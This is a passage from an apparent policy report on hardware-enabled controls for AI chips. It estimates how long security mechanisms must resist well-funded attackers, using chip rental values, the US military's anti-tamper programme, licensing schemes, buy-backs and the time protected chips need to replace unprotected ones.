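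The attacker won't know the carry-over in advance. Suppose it will be either 75 percent or zero, and the attacker can stop after the first break if it is zero. The attacker then risks $520 million for a chance to gain $2,354 million from the next three generations. Without discounting, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of 75 percent carry-over is above 22 percent. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the chance must be above 54 percent. A company's announcement that the next generation will keep the same security processor may give the attacker the confidence to start.

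## Using the delay when designing chips and rules

A regulator can also work backwards by deciding how much an attacker may gain, finding the age at which a chip is worth no more than that, and requiring the mechanism to withstand attack until the chips are that old.

### From a limit on value to a holding time

The limit for each chip depends on how many chips one attacker could collect:

Value allowed per chip = total value allowed ÷ number of chips

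Suppose a regulator expects that one smuggling network could collect 50,000 governed chips of the same generation. It wants the chips to be worth no more than $1 billion in total once the network breaks them, so that an attack costing $1 billion, the budget of Petrie's clandestine project, does not pay. The allowed value is then $20,000 per chip.

Suppose also that the chips rent for the same price as Zeoli's H100, which is $2.35 an hour in the fourth year and falls 18 percent every year after that.

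| Age of the chip when unlocked | Value left per chip |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $44,600 |
| 4 years | $32,600 |
| 5 years | $23,200 |
| 6 years | $16,000 |
| 7 years | $10,500 |
| 8 years | $6,500 |
| 9 years | $3,600 |

The value falls to $20,000 when the chips are about 5.4 years old. A regulator who assumed a constant rent and no earnings after six years would have calculated 4.3 years instead, which would have left the attacker with almost $30,000 per chip.

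The regulator then needs a margin, because rents may turn out higher than it expects. If the fourth-year rent is $2.74, the transaction price of mid-October 2026, the required age rises to 6.2 years.

The date of the break is uncertain too. Suppose it is equally likely to come two years before the expected date or two years after. An early break adds more value than a late one removes, so the regulator needs an extra half a year, or 6.7 years in total, to keep the average at $20,000. To stay within the limit even when the break comes early, it needs the full two extra years, or 8.2 in total.

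These figures are ages of chips, but a designer needs a development time. With dates in years from the release of the generation, a rough conversion is:

Required development time = required age + average purchase date − start date − half the rollout time

If the network buys its chips one year after release on average, starts work on the break six months before release and unlocks the chips steadily over two years, the break must take 6.7 + 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 7.2 years to develop. No designer could honestly promise that, because the range for a well-funded attacker started at six months and reached five years or more only in the slow case. The regulator therefore has to change one of the other numbers.

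Limiting the number of chips is the most promising option. If better export enforcement kept the network to 20,000 chips, the allowed value would be $50,000 per chip, and the required age, before adding margins, would drop from 5.4 years to 2.6. Slowing the rollout also reduces the required development time, by one year for every two years added to the rollout.

The regulator could also set the limit too high by confusing an attacker's budget with the cost of an attack. A project with $1 billion may find a method that costs $200 million. With 50,000 chips, that attack becomes unprofitable only when the value left in each chip falls below $4,000, which takes about 8.8 years. It is safer to use the cost of the cheapest attack that could plausibly work.

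The table would be different for other aims. A regulator trying to preserve a lead in computing power might require chips to resist attack until a stolen fleet's share of the world's stock falls to a tenth of its starting value. That takes 2.5 years if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and 5.7 years if it grows 1.5-fold. If the danger is a fixed capability, the holding time can't be based on obsolescence and has to be based on how long defenders need to prepare.

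### The US anti-tamper programme

The US Department of Defense has tried to set requirements in a similar way. Since 1999 its anti-tamper programme has told managers of weapons projects to protect critical technology that an enemy might capture, steal or buy. The department's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the current directive, defines anti-tamper work as engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation". According to AcqNotes' *Anti Tamper*, a guide to defence purchasing, each project's plan should state how long the protection should delay an enemy, and how much time and money a redesign would take after a compromise.

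Early work on anti-tamper design already took obsolescence into account. Huber and Scott (1999), in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, describe a process in which engineers identify the critical technology, the likely attackers, the weak points, the possible attacks and the damage, and then estimate how long exploitation would take. In their example, heavy protection for a custom processor in a weapon may be a waste if commercial products will overtake it within three to five years, because the enemy will soon be able to buy something as good.

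They also say that spending $10 million for five years of protection looks doubtful in a project with a $50 million development budget, but that ten years for the same money in a larger project looks much better. The processor example applies to governed chips only if the attacker can buy the newer product. An export ban is supposed to prevent that, so old chips under a ban deserve more protection than old processors in missiles.

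The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the programme several times. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) collected data on 17 weapons projects and found that protection was expensive:

- Two projects put the extra cost at 10 percent, or $31 million for one and $56 million for the other.
- One contractor estimated $3,372 per unit for future production, and officials said the work had contributed to a six-month delay.
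- Another project expected to spend $87 million on protecting two technologies, half of it on testing, and thought the work might take five years.

Costs and delays tended to be worse when managers added protection late. In one project, a protective coating made the system malfunction, and when a national laboratory tried to fix the problem, it melted key components. AI accelerators run hot and have crowded packages, so similar problems seem likely.

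It is much harder to say whether the programme delayed anyone. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) states that the auditors did not evaluate whether projects had enough protection. Four of five projects that had experience choosing protection had difficulty working out how much was enough. The Missile Defense Agency had built a model to help them decide, but the military services considered it too long and complex. The department later issued guidelines and started a two-day course, and GAO then closed its recommendations.

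GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* (2021), which covers the protection of military technology more broadly, recommended that the department develop ways to measure whether its safeguards were sufficient. In August 2023 officials said they were still finalising these measures. The 2015 directive requires evaluators from outside each project to test its protection, so classified results may exist. The public audits provide useful evidence about cost, but no figure for how long any protected system resisted attack.

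The military practice of keeping protection techniques secret will not transfer easily to AI chips. Huber and Scott explain that the department does this because knowing which technique protects a component would help an attacker. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want governed chips to have open designs, so that countries that do not trust one another can check them for backdoors. The required holding time therefore has to allow for attackers who study those designs.

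### Making a break take longer

Chip designers can lengthen an attack's development time by replacing the security processor in every generation, so that less work carries over from the previous break. In the earlier example, a full replacement made the second break take three years instead of one. But Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major changes to Nvidia's designs take about three years from design to rollout. A company that releases a new generation every year would therefore need about three security teams working in parallel. The chip maker pays for those teams and passes the cost on to buyers. A new design also lacks the old one's years of testing, so replacing a sound processor on a fixed schedule could make the next break easier.

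Designers can also put several kinds of protection on the same chip. Petrie suggests building some of his security blocks without random-number generators, some without public-key cryptography and some without any cryptography, so that one discovery does not defeat them all. The extra blocks take up little chip area, but the maker has to design and test each kind.

Some of these variants have a limited life. In one, a block records each licence by permanently writing to a tiny memory element called an antifuse. Petrie allows 2,000 antifuses for five years of daily licences. They would run out after about five and a half years, so a chip meant to be used for six would presumably stop accepting licences before then.

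The variant without cryptography gets weaker with age. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and every licence reveals up to 50 of them. Petrie calculates that after five years and about 100 licences, half the bits could be public. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 bits to forge a licence, which would take roughly a year at one guess per second. After eight years at the same rate of licensing, only about ten bits would be left to guess, and forging a licence would take 17 minutes. More memory would solve both problems, but designers would have to decide before manufacture how long the chip has to last.

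Firmware updates can remove a flaw from chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne describe two features that make these updates harder to avoid. Secure Boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection rejects firmware whose version number is lower than the one stored in the chip's secure memory. Rollback protection would have stopped owners from getting round Nvidia's mining limiter with an older driver. However, an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks a signature can sometimes make it accept altered firmware.

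The manufacturer has to keep producing updates for as long as the mechanism must hold, and owners have to interrupt their work to install them. Owners also have to trust whoever controls the updates, since that party could add surveillance or shut the chips down. Petrie and Aarne would require approval from several parties named in advance, which protects owners but could delay an urgent repair.

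Tamper-responding enclosures use up an attacker's samples, but they can also destroy an honest owner's chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms matters in a large cluster. If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about two a week, or $3 million a year at $30,000 each. The enclosures may also keep technicians from repairing faulty chips.

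Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation required it and 20 percent with strong political support. On a $40,000 chip, those limits are $400 to $800, $2,000 and $8,000. The 10 percent that the two weapons projects reported would exceed the 5 percent limit for ordinary regulation.

### Cutting the payoff short

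Expiring licences limit the gain from attacks that fall short of a full break. An attacker who steals a batch of three-day licences gets three days of computing, and an authoriser who learns that some chips have been smuggled can stop renewing the licences for those chips. Licences also make firmware updates more effective if the authoriser refuses to license chips that run old versions. They do not stop an attacker who has disabled the licence check.

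Running such a system is a large job. If a million chips had 1,000 security blocks each and every block needed two licences a day, the authoriser would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Owners would have to collect and return them, which is awkward for AI developers who keep their clusters off the internet for security. Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the authoriser's keys would permanently disable the chips. A network failure could stop them temporarily, so he recommends licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on storage devices. Shorter licences give the regulator more control but leave owners less time to deal with a failure.

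A manufacturer can end software support and stop selling spare parts for old chips, but this probably does more harm than good as a defence against a state. It costs the manufacturer almost nothing and may even increase sales of new chips. However, it hurts universities and small companies that use old hardware, while a state can do its own maintenance. Ending support also ends security updates, which makes the remaining chips easier to break.

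Buying back old chips removes them from the market before an attacker can get them. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the future earnings of the four-year-old chip in the example are worth about $25,000, so buying 100,000 of them would cost a government $2.5 billion. Waiting until the chips are six years old would halve the cost. A deposit that buyers get back when they return a chip would move the burden from taxpayers to owners, whose money would be tied up for years.

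A buy-back only gets chips from owners who are willing to sell to the government. Smugglers will keep their chips if they expect to earn more by unlocking them, and a foreign buyer under an export ban may offer more than the government does. A buy-back is most useful when a large cloud company is about to sell a whole generation of chips at once. A regulator could also require owners to destroy retired chips and prove it, which would cost the public little, but owners would lose the resale value.

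### The case for and against short lives

Large cloud companies plan to use their servers for five or six years, and they have kept some chips in service for eight or more. A regulator could refuse to license any governed chip after its fourth year, which is about when a chip typically stops being used for frontier AI work. Owners would then have to replace chips whose circuits contain flaws that no update can fix.

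The owner of the chip in the example would lose $32,600, about 30 percent of the chip's lifetime earnings, but would still profit because rents were so high in 2023. In a calmer market, a $40,000 chip might earn $12,000 a year from the start. Four years of that income are worth about $38,000 at a discount rate of 10 percent, so the buyer would lose money without the later years. On a straight-line schedule, the yearly depreciation charge would also rise from $6,667 to $10,000.

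An attacker with a working break can ignore a licence cut-off, and the cut-off may create new attackers. An owner whose chip is about to stop working altogether has $32,600 to gain by breaking it, and so has more reason to do so than an owner who can still use an old chip for permitted work. If a million chips expired together, the market for a method of keeping them running would be worth up to $32.6 billion.

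Short lives therefore make sense mainly when owners physically give up the chips and someone checks that they have. Even then, the regulator should compare the cost with the cost of slowing rollout or catching smugglers. If the first generation has a serious flaw that no update can fix, early replacement may be worth the money. As a general policy, it seems better to let honest owners keep their old chips under licence and inspection, and to replace the security design often enough that breaking one generation doesn't help much with breaking the next.

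### How long protected chips take to replace the rest

The long life of chips is also a problem for the defender, because it keeps unprotected chips in use after protected ones go on sale. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development. They count from the day the manufacturer starts serious work on the design, and add two periods:

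| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Add the protection to all leading chip designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Wait until older chips are no longer useful at the frontier | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

Petrie and Aarne call the first period a rough estimate, and Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. The second comes from Epoch AI's data on how quickly new generations of Nvidia chips overtake old ones. If manufacturers began in January 2027, protected chips would take over between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but even their shortest estimate, counted from their report's publication in April 2025, ends around the start of 2029.

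The second period assumes that the world's stock of chips keeps growing quickly. If every new chip is protected and no old ones are retired, a stock growing 2.5-fold a year would be 8 percent unprotected after 2.7 years and 3 percent after 3.9. At 1.5-fold growth, reaching those shares would take 6.1 and 8.8 years, and the whole process would take 7.1 to 12.8. An agreement that slowed chip production would therefore slow the arrival of the chips needed to enforce it. If production stopped, unprotected chips would disappear only as they failed or their owners retired them.

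Ansari gives a similar estimate of 18 months to four years of research and development, followed by about four more years until the chips are sufficiently widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari takes both figures from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. Aarne also co-wrote the other estimate, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be. The two estimates also measure different things, because protected chips can be widespread while unprotected ones are still useful at the frontier. Ansari points out that the wait is about as long as the period in which a few companies will still dominate chip manufacturing, and governments need that concentration to impose a mechanism on nearly every chip.

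For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues consider protection that can be added to existing chips especially valuable. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network controller that connects a chip to the rest of its cluster, or plugging a monitoring device into a spare slot in the server. Either would be quicker than redesigning the chip, but an owner could disconnect it more easily than protection built into the chip. Changing the firmware would be quicker still, but would depend on the security the chip already has.

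Until such measures cover most older chips, an attacker who can get unprotected chips has little reason to break protected ones. The first governed chips may therefore face few serious attacks in their early years, and regulators could easily mistake that for evidence of strong security. The incentive to attack will grow as unprotected chips become scarce, and a state that expects this can start developing an attack as soon as the first governed chips go on sale.
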